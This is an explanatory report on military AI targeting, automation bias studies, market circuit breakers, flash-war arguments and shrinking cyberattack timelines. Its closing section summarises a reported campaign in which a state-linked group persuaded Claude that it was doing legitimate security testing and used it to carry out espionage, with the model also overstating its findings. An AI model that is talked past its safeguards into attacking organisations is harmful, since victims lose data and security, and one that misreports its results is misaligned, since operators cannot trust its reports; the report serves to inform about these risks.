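By September, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. Staff draw on more public information about civilian activity, and they must do more to refresh planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official database, so a false entry that an analyst fixes in one place may remain in another.

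Automated flags could give reviewers more time for doubtful targets. If the software flagged 50 of 1,000 targets, the fifty reviewers would have 12 hours for each of those on the first day, instead of 36 minutes for each of the 1,000. The other 950 would then get almost no human attention, so reviewers would be unlikely to catch a school that the software had missed. Some defence officials and outside experts still expect bad intelligence to cause deadly errors. CENTCOM could test the new checks on old target lists with known mistakes, and Minab would be an obvious first case.

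Maven's older record is a reason for such a test. The Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Palantir has changed the system a good deal since then, so it may now be more accurate.

### Whether officers catch a machine's mistakes

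Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment on this in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022 as part of a larger survey in nine countries.

Each participant looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether they belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Participants did five practice rounds and then ten scored rounds, which allowed 10 or 7 seconds each and hid parts of the aircraft. The participant answered and then, in most rounds, received advice. The screen described the source of the advice as either an AI system or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Kahn and colleagues made the advice right or wrong at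 random. The participant could then keep or change the first answer.

The main comparison uses the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed the answer to follow wrong advice (automation bias) | 3.9 per cent | 9.0 per cent |
| Did not change the answer when the advice was right (algorithm aversion) | 44.4 per cent | 45.1 per cent |
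| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3 per cent | 18.2 per cent |

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. The last row adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. Its figures are about twice those for automation bias because it leaves out the rounds in which the advice was right. Its 95 per cent intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for the public, do not overlap.

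Cadets also adjusted their trust sensibly, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, while the public hardly took the testing into account.

The result for algorithm aversion is weaker than it looks. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and had AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 519, which is close to the number in the table. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who rightly kept that answer would be counted as averse. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer. Algorithm aversion is still a real danger, and they cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification.

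Kahn and colleagues suggest that training explains the cadets' advantage but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, with an average practice score of 77 per cent against the public's 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. Adjusting for practice scores accounts for this only if the scores capture the whole difference in skill. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and none had yet served as an officer in a war.

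Even a low rate of automation bias matters at volume. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Reviewers who behaved like the cadets would approve about four of them, and reviewers who behaved like the public about nine. This assumes that reviewers have independent evidence. The cadets could see the wing tips, whereas the officers who approved Minab had an entry that agreed with the rest of the file. The experiment also did not vary review time in a way that would show whether 36 minutes is better than 86 seconds.

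Better software may make human reviewers more likely to accept its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues review earlier research that found people made more errors by following automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### Options the commander never sees

Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, worries in *The Triage Trap* about what the software leaves out, whereas automation bias concerns advice that a person can see and weigh. Talbert argues that a system that searches thousands of images and highlights one building has already made most of the decision. The commander can approve or reject that building, but cannot choose another target, or a different reading of the evidence, that the system ranked too low to show.

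Suppose software sifts 10,000 sites and presents 100 as possible targets. Reviewers can find a school among the 100 if they look hard enough, but they cannot tell from the list that the software left out a wedding as a possible explanation for some activity, or that it ranked a less destructive target 101st. More review time does not reveal these omissions unless reviewers can look outside the list.

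Talbert describes a training exercise in which a system watching hotel cameras lost a man who left by a side exit with his head lowered. The system ranked that camera below others with better matches, and an analyst found him only by rewinding the footage by hand after another sensor suggested he had gone. Talbert presents the exercise only as an illustration, and it cannot show how often this happens. He adds that an opponent can learn what a system tends to overlook and use those gaps to hide.

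He proposes that doctrine should require systems to show rival explanations and alternative targets, even where this takes more time. The person who finds a target should not be the one who authorises the strike. Analysts should record their own judgement before they see the machine's confidence score, and the officer who approves should write one sentence on why this target qualifies now. Questioning a target should be as easy as approving it, since people will tend to approve if questioning takes five clicks and approval takes one. He admits that these measures need more staff, that people under pressure will find ways round them, and that they make no sense when a ship has seconds to stop a missile.

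At Minab, the missing information was a colleague's note, which went unseen because databases were not connected, not because of a ranking algorithm. Information was filtered out in this way before AI, but AI extends the filtering to far more material. AI can also help fix the problem, because software can search old notes for a mention of a school much faster than people can.

### The rules on human judgement

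The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to weapon systems with autonomous functions, whereas Maven produces recommendations for people, who then decide. Pentagon policy also requires that people select all targets, according to Defense One. The directive sets no minimum time for a review and does not define how much judgment is appropriate.

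By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that asks governments to train users to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. A United Nations group of experts on autonomous weapons included similar wording in a text in May 2025. The declaration is not legally binding, and the experts' text is only a draft.

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What is feasible depends partly on the time available, and software that can compare a target with public maps in seconds makes more checking feasible, even for a hurried commander. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence".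 The State Department said the mission's report was not credible.

The Pentagon has few people to enforce its guidelines. Its office for responsible AI had filled three of ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The agency also found that AI weapons projects do not always follow the guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

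### The military's defence

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said in March that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Pentagon officials say Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself. Supporters say that if the machine sorts the data, people have more time to think about the hard cases.

Minab reflects badly on this argument but does not refute it. By most accounts, people made the mistake, and a decent automated comparison of old and new images would have caught it. CENTCOM responded by using AI for more checking. The Fort Polk exercise also showed that officers can spend the time saved on judgement when a rule protects that time.

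But nothing obliges a commander to spend the saved time this way. Cooper describes the benefit as acting before the enemy can respond, which uses that time to move faster. If CNN's sources are right, commanders at the start of the war had prepared for weeks and had been warned, and still chose to proceed. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

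The time reviewers spent on each target and the share of proposed targets they rejected would test the claim that people really review each one. Rejecting one in ten would show that reviewers were exercising judgement, while a rejection rate near zero could mean either that the target lists were excellent or that reviewers approved them without real scrutiny. The remarks by Cooper and Stanley that Klare quotes include neither figure.

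## Automatic halts in financial markets and whether they would work in war

The officers who reviewed targets in Iran had to find each mistake themselves. Financial exchanges also rely on automatic rules that stop everyone at once. A *circuit breaker* halts activity that crosses a preset threshold, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. US regulators and exchanges wrote many of their current rules after an afternoon crash in 2010, and several writers on military AI have since proposed similar rules for weapons.

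### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices had been falling all day on bad economic and political news from Europe. Shortly after 2:41 p.m. in New York, they dropped a further 5 to 6 per cent in about four minutes, and by 3 p.m. most had recovered. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points and regained nearly all of them. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash* that no news could explain either the sudden drop or the recovery.

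Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, published the findings of their joint investigation on 30 September 2010. Their *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* traced the crash to a fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, that wanted to protect its shares against a further fall. At 2:32 p.m. the company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, and is traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). A program sold the contracts at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

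Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much. They soon began to sell these contracts, largely to one another, and the regulators compared the contracts to a hot potato. In the last 14 seconds before the pause, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

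This trading raised the volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster. Suppose the market trades 50,000 contracts a minute and the program therefore sells 4,500. If fast traders double the volume by passing contracts back and forth, the program sells 9,000 a minute, even though there are no new investors to buy them.

Other buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28 p.m. the remaining orders to buy E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. At that moment a CME rule called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The rule applies when a chain of automatic orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points either way. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. An auction then set the reopening price. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon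 began to climb.

Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Once those firms stopped trading, the only bids left for some shares were placeholders of one cent. Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later. Between 2:40 and 3 p.m. more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Pausing protected each firm that did it, but because the market stayed open, it made trading more dangerous for everyone who remained.

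### What later research disputes

CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the emphasis on one seller. CME Group (2010) calculated that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, and that the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low point. More than half of the seller's sales came while prices were rising again. CME Group had its exchange's reputation to protect, but its figures fit the regulators' finding that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. They make it harder to blame the program alone for the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich and colleagues still side with the regulators, because their simulation shows that a large, clumsy sale can produce such a crash when traders are already nervous.

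The high-frequency traders may have behaved much as they always did. Another study titled *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini trade by account on 6 May and the three days before it. The high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same pattern during the crash as earlier in the week. Slower firms that also traded as middlemen changed their pattern. The two groups' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

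The study suggests that the fast traders did some harm to slower ones. On the three earlier days, they made 34 per cent of all purchases that accepted an existing offer, but 58 per cent of such purchases among the last 100 contracts before a price rise. They were accepting slower traders' offers just before those offers became too cheap, and they did much the same on 6 May. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC, and the regulators' joint findings drew on an early version of their study.

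In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*, or placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. He pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he also admitted adding to the imbalance between sell and buy orders on 6 May, when his program's orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side.

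But the program kept its orders at least three or four price steps away from the best offer, and Sarao cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest fall. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders so far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They think Sarao is highly unlikely to have caused the crash, though they concede that nobody can rule out an effect on other traders' programs.

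Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen suggest another cause in a third paper, *The Flash Crash*. Normally, if the S&P 500 is cheaper in Chicago than in New York, traders buy in Chicago and sell in New York, which spreads the pressure of a large sale across both markets. Menkveld and Yueshen found signs that this trading broke down, leaving the seller dependent on buyers in Chicago. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, the gap between the markets widened across many shares before prices plunged.

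Researchers also disagree about whether the five-second pause ended the crash. CME Group credits it with giving traders time to enter new orders. Aldrich and colleagues point to faulty data: reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund arrived later and later as the crash began, so traders may have been looking at old prices without knowing it. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the system began to label the reports as late. Prices recovered at once. The pause may have caused the recovery, helped to correct the data, or just come shortly before both.

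Five seconds is long enough for a program to submit a new order but hardly long enough for people to discuss one. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke.

### The safeguards now in force

US stock exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. In 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, so the Flash Crash did not trigger the breakers. The SEC approved lower thresholds in 2012, along with price bands for individual shares. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, on the SEC's site for investors, explains the current rules.

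| Safeguard | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7 per cent from the previous close, before 3:25 p.m. | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, level 2 | Down 13 per cent, before 3:25 p.m. | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | Down 20 per cent at any time | Markets close for the day |
| Price band, larger companies' shares above $3 | 5 per cent from the average price of the last five minutes | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |
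| Price band, other shares above $3 | 10 per cent from the same average | The same |

Bands are wider for cheaper shares, and most of them double in the last 25 minutes of the day. With an average price of $40, Accenture could not have traded below $38, and trading would have paused for five minutes instead of the price falling to one cent.

Price bands act far more often than market-wide halts. According to the *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Plan Operating Committee, the exchanges' committee that runs the bands, prices reached the edge of a band 97,195 times in 2025. Of those cases, 10,763 led to a pause, about 43 on an average day, up from 8,787 pauses in 2024. In the rest, about eight in nine, a trade or a cancelled order resolved the problem within 15 seconds. The committee saw no need to change the bands.

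Exchanges are extending trading into the night, when fewer people are watching. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands of at least 20 per cent between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., with a planned start on 6 December 2026. Prices that reach these bands will not trigger an automatic pause, but a share's main exchange can halt trading in it for the rest of the night.

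*Pre-trade limits* stop a bad order before it reaches an exchange. Since 2011, SEC rules have required brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes. The trading firm Knight Capital had no effective limits of this kind on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders. The eighth ran old code that kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests.

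In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 shares, and lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the fault, engineers removed the new software from the seven working servers, which caused them to send unwanted orders too. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that received the shares, but had not connected that limit to any control that could stop trading.

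After Knight's loss, exchanges began offering firms *kill switches*, which cancel a firm's open orders and block new ones. European Union rules have required trading firms to have one since 2018. Some act automatically when a firm passes a limit, but others depend on a person recognising the problem, which took Knight's staff most of an hour.

Some exchanges also slow every order slightly. IEX, a US exchange, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds, roughly a thousandth of the time it takes to blink. The delay gives IEX's computers time to update some prices before a faster trader can exploit an old one, but it is far too short for a person to react.

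Albert Kyle, one of Kirilenko's co-authors, would slow trading much further. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) describes his proposal, in which traders would state the maximum speed of each purchase and the exchange would complete it gradually over the day. If Waddell & Reed had spread its sale over a full trading day, it would have sold about 190 contracts a minute instead of about 3,750.

### How halts have performed

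US markets halted trading on 9 March 2020, according to JD Supra, and again on 12, 16 and 18 March, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. Each halt came after the S&P 500 had fallen 7 per cent. The index closed down 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 per cent on those days, and never reached the next threshold, a 13 per cent fall.

A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market without causing harm. The SEC's *Notice of Filing* (2021) records that the New York Stock Exchange then asked to make the rule permanent. The exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without it. The Federal Reserve was also intervening heavily that month.

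China's rule on automatic halts failed in its first week. From 4 January 2016, a 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it reached the first within 15 minutes of the market opening, and the second within about two minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule from the next day.

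The two Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States. After the first halt, investors had good reason to sell at once, before a second halt closed the market. But the market was already weak, and investors feared that the government was about to lift a ban on share sales by large shareholders, so the rule was probably not the only cause of the selling.

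*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, explains how an approaching halt can speed a fall in share prices. In its model, some investors value shares more highly than others and borrow to buy more of them. If an investor with $100 borrows $300 and holds $400 of shares, a 25 per cent fall wipes out the $100. The investor can sell as prices fall while the market is open, but not during a halt, and so has a reason to sell before one begins.

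Investors who have borrowed therefore sell before the threshold, leaving more shares with investors who value them less. The price falls and swings more widely, which makes it more likely to reach the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. But the model leaves out panic and programming errors, so it cannot be used to measure how much a pause helps when people have made a mistake.

The sell-off in AI shares in autumn 2026 probably did not trigger a market-wide halt, which requires the S&P 500 to fall 7 per cent in a day. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, which contains many technology companies, closed down 5.5 per cent on 5 November, and the S&P 500 covers a broader mix of companies. Price bands almost certainly paused some individual shares, as they do on ordinary days.

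### The flash-war argument

Paul Scharre, who wrote about nuclear stability with Horowitz in 2019, compares markets and war in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). Regulators can take a share off the market when its price moves too fast, he writes, whereas battlefields have no such fail-safe. Together with Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, an earlier essay on autonomous weapons, his article gives an argument with five premises:

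1. Each side lets machines act by themselves, because the slower side would lose.
2. Neither side can predict how the other's machines will respond.
3. The machines answer each other with increasing force.
4. This happens too fast for people to stop it.
5. When people do notice, neither side can safely stop first.

Armed forces have a motive to automate because speed is an advantage, and Chinese military writers have speculated about a "battlefield singularity" at which combat outpaces human decisions. In Iran, though, US officers still approved the targets. Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton argue in *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that escalation is possible even with human approval. A commander with minutes to respond to Russian tanks near the Polish-Lithuanian border might simply accept the software's proposal.

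Programs that react to each other can behave unpredictably, as is well documented in commerce. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price *The Making of a Fly*, a genetics textbook. One set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27, and the book reached $23.6 million. Starting from $50, that would take about 55 rounds. Interactions between opposing militaries' programs are harder to predict because each side keeps its software secret.

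Unpredictable responses do not necessarily escalate. If each response is 20 per cent stronger than the last, the twentieth is about 38 times as strong as the original attack, but if each is 20 per cent weaker, the twentieth is about 1 per cent as strong. Brown, Gould and Hamilton expect escalation because developers would design the software to win. A program that only blocks incoming attacks would not cause the same escalation.

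The claim about speed fits computer networks best. The essay in Defense One describes a hypothetical case in which two countries' defences automatically trace an intrusion and attack its source, so one attempted theft of information sets off a widening exchange of attacks. On a physical battlefield, drones and missiles run out. Two swarms might destroy each other in minutes, but people would usually have to decide whether to send more, and moving the replacements would take time.

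If country B stops hacking back while country A's software keeps attacking, B is exposed, so this is again a prisoner's dilemma. Governments can escape it with outside help, as India and Pakistan did after four days of fighting in 2025, but four days is a long time when software is attacking. The argument is strongest as a warning about a destructive first exchange. That exchange would become a long war only if leaders treated it as intended or believed that stopping would be worse than continuing.

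No known war has begun this way, so the argument relies heavily on the Flash Crash, and writers disagree about what happened there. Brown, Gould and Hamilton call high-frequency trading programs the main drivers of the crash and say that human selling made it worse. The work of Kirilenko and colleagues casts doubt on the first claim, and Frazier credits human intervention with the recovery. The Defense One essay concludes that a person in the decision process can act as a "human circuit breaker". That describes Petrov's role in 1983 fairly well, but in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 the futures pause was automatic and ended before anyone could have worked out what had gone wrong.

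### What a halt needs

Market halts work under four conditions that war rarely provides.

| Condition | Financial markets | Armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| One authority over everyone | Exchanges can refuse all orders, and regulators can compel exchanges | Nobody controls both sides' forces |
| A shared, measurable signal | A published price or index | Each side has its own partial and secret picture |
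| A cheap pause | Traders wait, usually for minutes | A side may lose ground, ships or the initiative |
| Acts that can be cancelled | Exchanges can undo trades | Deaths are permanent |

A halt that covers only part of a market can do harm. The British pound trades mostly through banks and electronic platforms around the world, with no single exchange in charge. When the pound fell suddenly in October 2016, the futures exchange CME automatically paused trading in pound futures. According to a 2017 report from the Bank for International Settlements, dealers who relied on CME's prices seem to have withdrawn from the rest of the market as a result. A halt in war would also be partial if only one side used it, because a commander can stop his own drones but not the enemy's.

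The S&P 500 is a good trigger for market halts because everyone can see it and nobody disputes its value. Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose an "escalation metric" that would combine factors such as the number of combatants, new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Governments would disagree about the data, which each side hides or exaggerates. A single strike on a nuclear command post might barely raise the metric, although it would be far more dangerous than sending in several thousand infantry. An attacker could also use decoys to trigger a halt when it suited him, much as Sarao misled other traders with orders he meant to cancel.

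A trader who has to wait 15 minutes still owns the same shares, but an armoured column moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 7.5 kilometres in that time. A pause also helps whichever side has already taken what it wanted. For the drone swarms that Altmann and Sauer describe, even a pause of seconds could be too long.

Some hostile acts can be reversed. The United States released the envoys it had seized from the *Trent*, and a state can often restore a computer system from backups. Losing an uncrewed aircraft leaves more room for restraint than losing a crew. After Iran shot down a US drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that the likely deaths would have been out of proportion. A halt would be most practical where both sides are mainly losing machines and data.

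### Proposals for military circuit breakers

Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose that arms treaties require a circuit breaker in all AI systems that direct or advise on the use of weapons. If the escalation metric rose too fast, the breaker would pause or reduce offensive action on every side. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening. Brown, Gould and Hamilton cite the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent for international cooperation.

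Chemical weapons inspectors can count stockpiles and visit factories. A circuit breaker would be a few lines of code inside a secret weapon, and its owner could remove the code after an inspection. Surveillance is also hard to separate from attack, because each side could use it during a pause to choose its next targets.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton concede that an aggressor might reach its goals while staying below the threshold. They want a metric that captures subtler aggression and would let defenders respond proportionately during a pause. But each government in a conflict tends to describe its own attacks as a response, so this exception could let the attacks continue. Brown, Gould and Hamilton also accept that defenders might suffer short-term defeats in return for a lower risk of a wider war. A country that could lose its capital in the first days would be unlikely to sign.

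Combatants have exploited ceasefires. In October 1973 the UN Security Council called for a ceasefire between Israel and its Arab opponents, but fighting continued, with each side blaming the other, and Israeli forces completed their encirclement of Egypt's Third Army. The Soviet Union threatened to intervene, and the United States put its nuclear forces on higher alert. An approaching ceasefire can also speed up the fighting, much like the magnet effect in markets. In August 2006, after a UN resolution called for an end to the war in Lebanon, Israel enlarged its ground offensive there in the days before the ceasefire began.

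Leaders with a hot line can at least agree on a pause in a particular crisis, without a formula. Brokers' safeguards on their own orders also transfer to war better than market-wide halts, because they need no agreement with an opponent. A military can limit how many targets a weapon may attack, over what area and for how long, and can require it to stop if it loses contact. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already requires autonomous weapons to stay within the time and area that commanders intend and, if they cannot, to end the attack or ask an operator. An enemy that learned these limits could try to wait them out, but could not use them to switch off every defence at once.

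Such limits can fail, as they did at Knight. The firm had a written limit, a warning in staff inboxes and engineers on hand, but none of these stopped the orders. A limit on a weapon has to be connected to its firing mechanism.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton also want the Pentagon's AI office to test circuit breakers in simulations of escalation, which would not require a treaty. In these tests, one side should know the threshold in advance and be rewarded for winning, because a real opponent would probably learn the rule and plan around it.

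## Cyberattacks and the time defenders have to respond

The flash-war argument applies best to computer networks, where software already stops many attacks before any person sees them. Most of the attackers are criminals and spies. Defenders fall behind mainly because routine maintenance is slow. Thousands of organisations have to patch the same programs, and some take months.

An attack often begins with a *vulnerability*, a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's makers did not intend. The attacker and the defender then each have a series of steps to complete.

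| Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|
| Finds a flaw, or reads about one that somebody has published | Learns of the flaw from a researcher, the software's maker or an attack |
| Builds a working attack | Waits for the maker to write a patch, an update that repairs the flaw |
| Breaks into one computer | Tests the patch and installs it on every affected machine |
| Spreads to other computers | Notices the intruder |
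| Steals the data or locks it for ransom | Cuts the intruder off and repairs the damage |

An attacker who finds a software flaw first can finish the attack before the defender starts repairs. If the flaw is published first, both start on the same day, but the attacker needs only one unrepaired machine, while the defender has to repair them all. Skipping tests to get updates out faster is also risky. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to restart many of the machines by hand, which took days.

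### How fast each side moves

Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins, measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that it was minus 7 days in 2025, meaning the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

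A few extreme cases can produce a negative average. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average is minus 7 days, although defenders had five days in nine cases out of ten. Mandiant's average for 2023 was five days after its analysts removed 15 outliers, and would have been 47 days with them included. The trend since 2018 is too steep for outliers to explain, but the latest average is a poor measure of how long defenders have to patch a typical flaw.

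CrowdStrike reports that in the first half of 2026, 88 per cent of the exploitation it saw of flaws with published attack code came within 48 hours of the code's publication. On 29 April a researcher published code for a flaw in the Linux operating system, and a group linked to Belarus was using the flaw about 20 hours later. The 88 per cent figure covers only attacks that happened, so it does not measure the chance that a newly published flaw will be attacked within two days. The 2026 edition also counts automated attacks for the first time, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), so comparisons with earlier editions are unreliable.

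Criminals' average breakout time, the time they take to move from the first computer they break into to another, fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 minutes in 2025. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a group that steals data or demands a ransom. Mandiant reports that the median time for this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so criminals saved this time by organising their work better.

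Defenders have become slower at installing patches. Verizon, which sells security services, studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, CyberScoop reports. The organisations had fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38 per cent. Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in attacks through software flaws more to this backlog than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Another security company, Rapid7 (2026), counted 146 newly published serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

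| Measure | Measured by | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch release to first attack, mean | Mandiant | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| Entry to spread, mean | CrowdStrike | 98 minutes (2021) | 29 minutes (2025) |
| Break-in to hand-off, median | Mandiant | Over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds (2025) |
| Full installation of a patch, median | Verizon | 32 days (2024) | 43 days (2025) |
| Entry to detection, median | Mandiant | 78 days (2018) | 14 days (2025) |

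Mandiant and Verizon, like CrowdStrike, sell security services and see mainly their own customers and cases. Detection time is the one measure on which defenders have clearly improved. The median time to detect an intruder fell from 146 days in 2015 to a low of 10 in 2023, according to SecurityWeek, before it rose slowly again. For espionage it was still 122 days in 2025. Some intruders stayed for almost 400 days, by which time organisations that keep their logs for 90 days had long since deleted the record of how the intruders got in.

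Patching takes weeks, but an intruder can spread through a network in half an hour, so defenders' last chance to limit the damage often comes within that half hour. A security analyst who spent 24 minutes on each alert would have about five minutes left to act, and none if another alert came first. The number of alerts is growing, partly because companies now run their own AI agents. CrowdStrike found that the agents' activity generates 2.5 times as many leads for its investigators as manual activity does.

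### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Attack times had been falling for years before language models could do much of the work of an attack. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year AI directly caused breaches, and attributes most breaches to human and organisational failures. CrowdStrike also says the trend began before the newest models, but it expects those models to shorten attack times further.

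Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which an AI model did most of the work. In mid-September 2025 the company found that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The operators had persuaded the model that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second, and confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

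People still approved the important steps, but this hardly slowed the attackers. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings before approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours sorting through a victim's database and the operator reviewed the results in five to twenty minutes. At the first ratio, one operator could supervise 24 to 30 jobs at once, if no two needed attention at the same time.

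The operators lost some time checking Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, at least with the models of that time. The company took ten days to map the campaign, banning accounts and warning victims as it went. Its account is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic can observe only its own model and did not name the victims.

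### The attack on HAWK

AI can also find a flaw before anyone depends on the design. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender, designed to withstand future quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, asked for such schemes in 2022, and HAWK survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who didn't specialize in the field, found a much faster attack than those already known in 60 hours for about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

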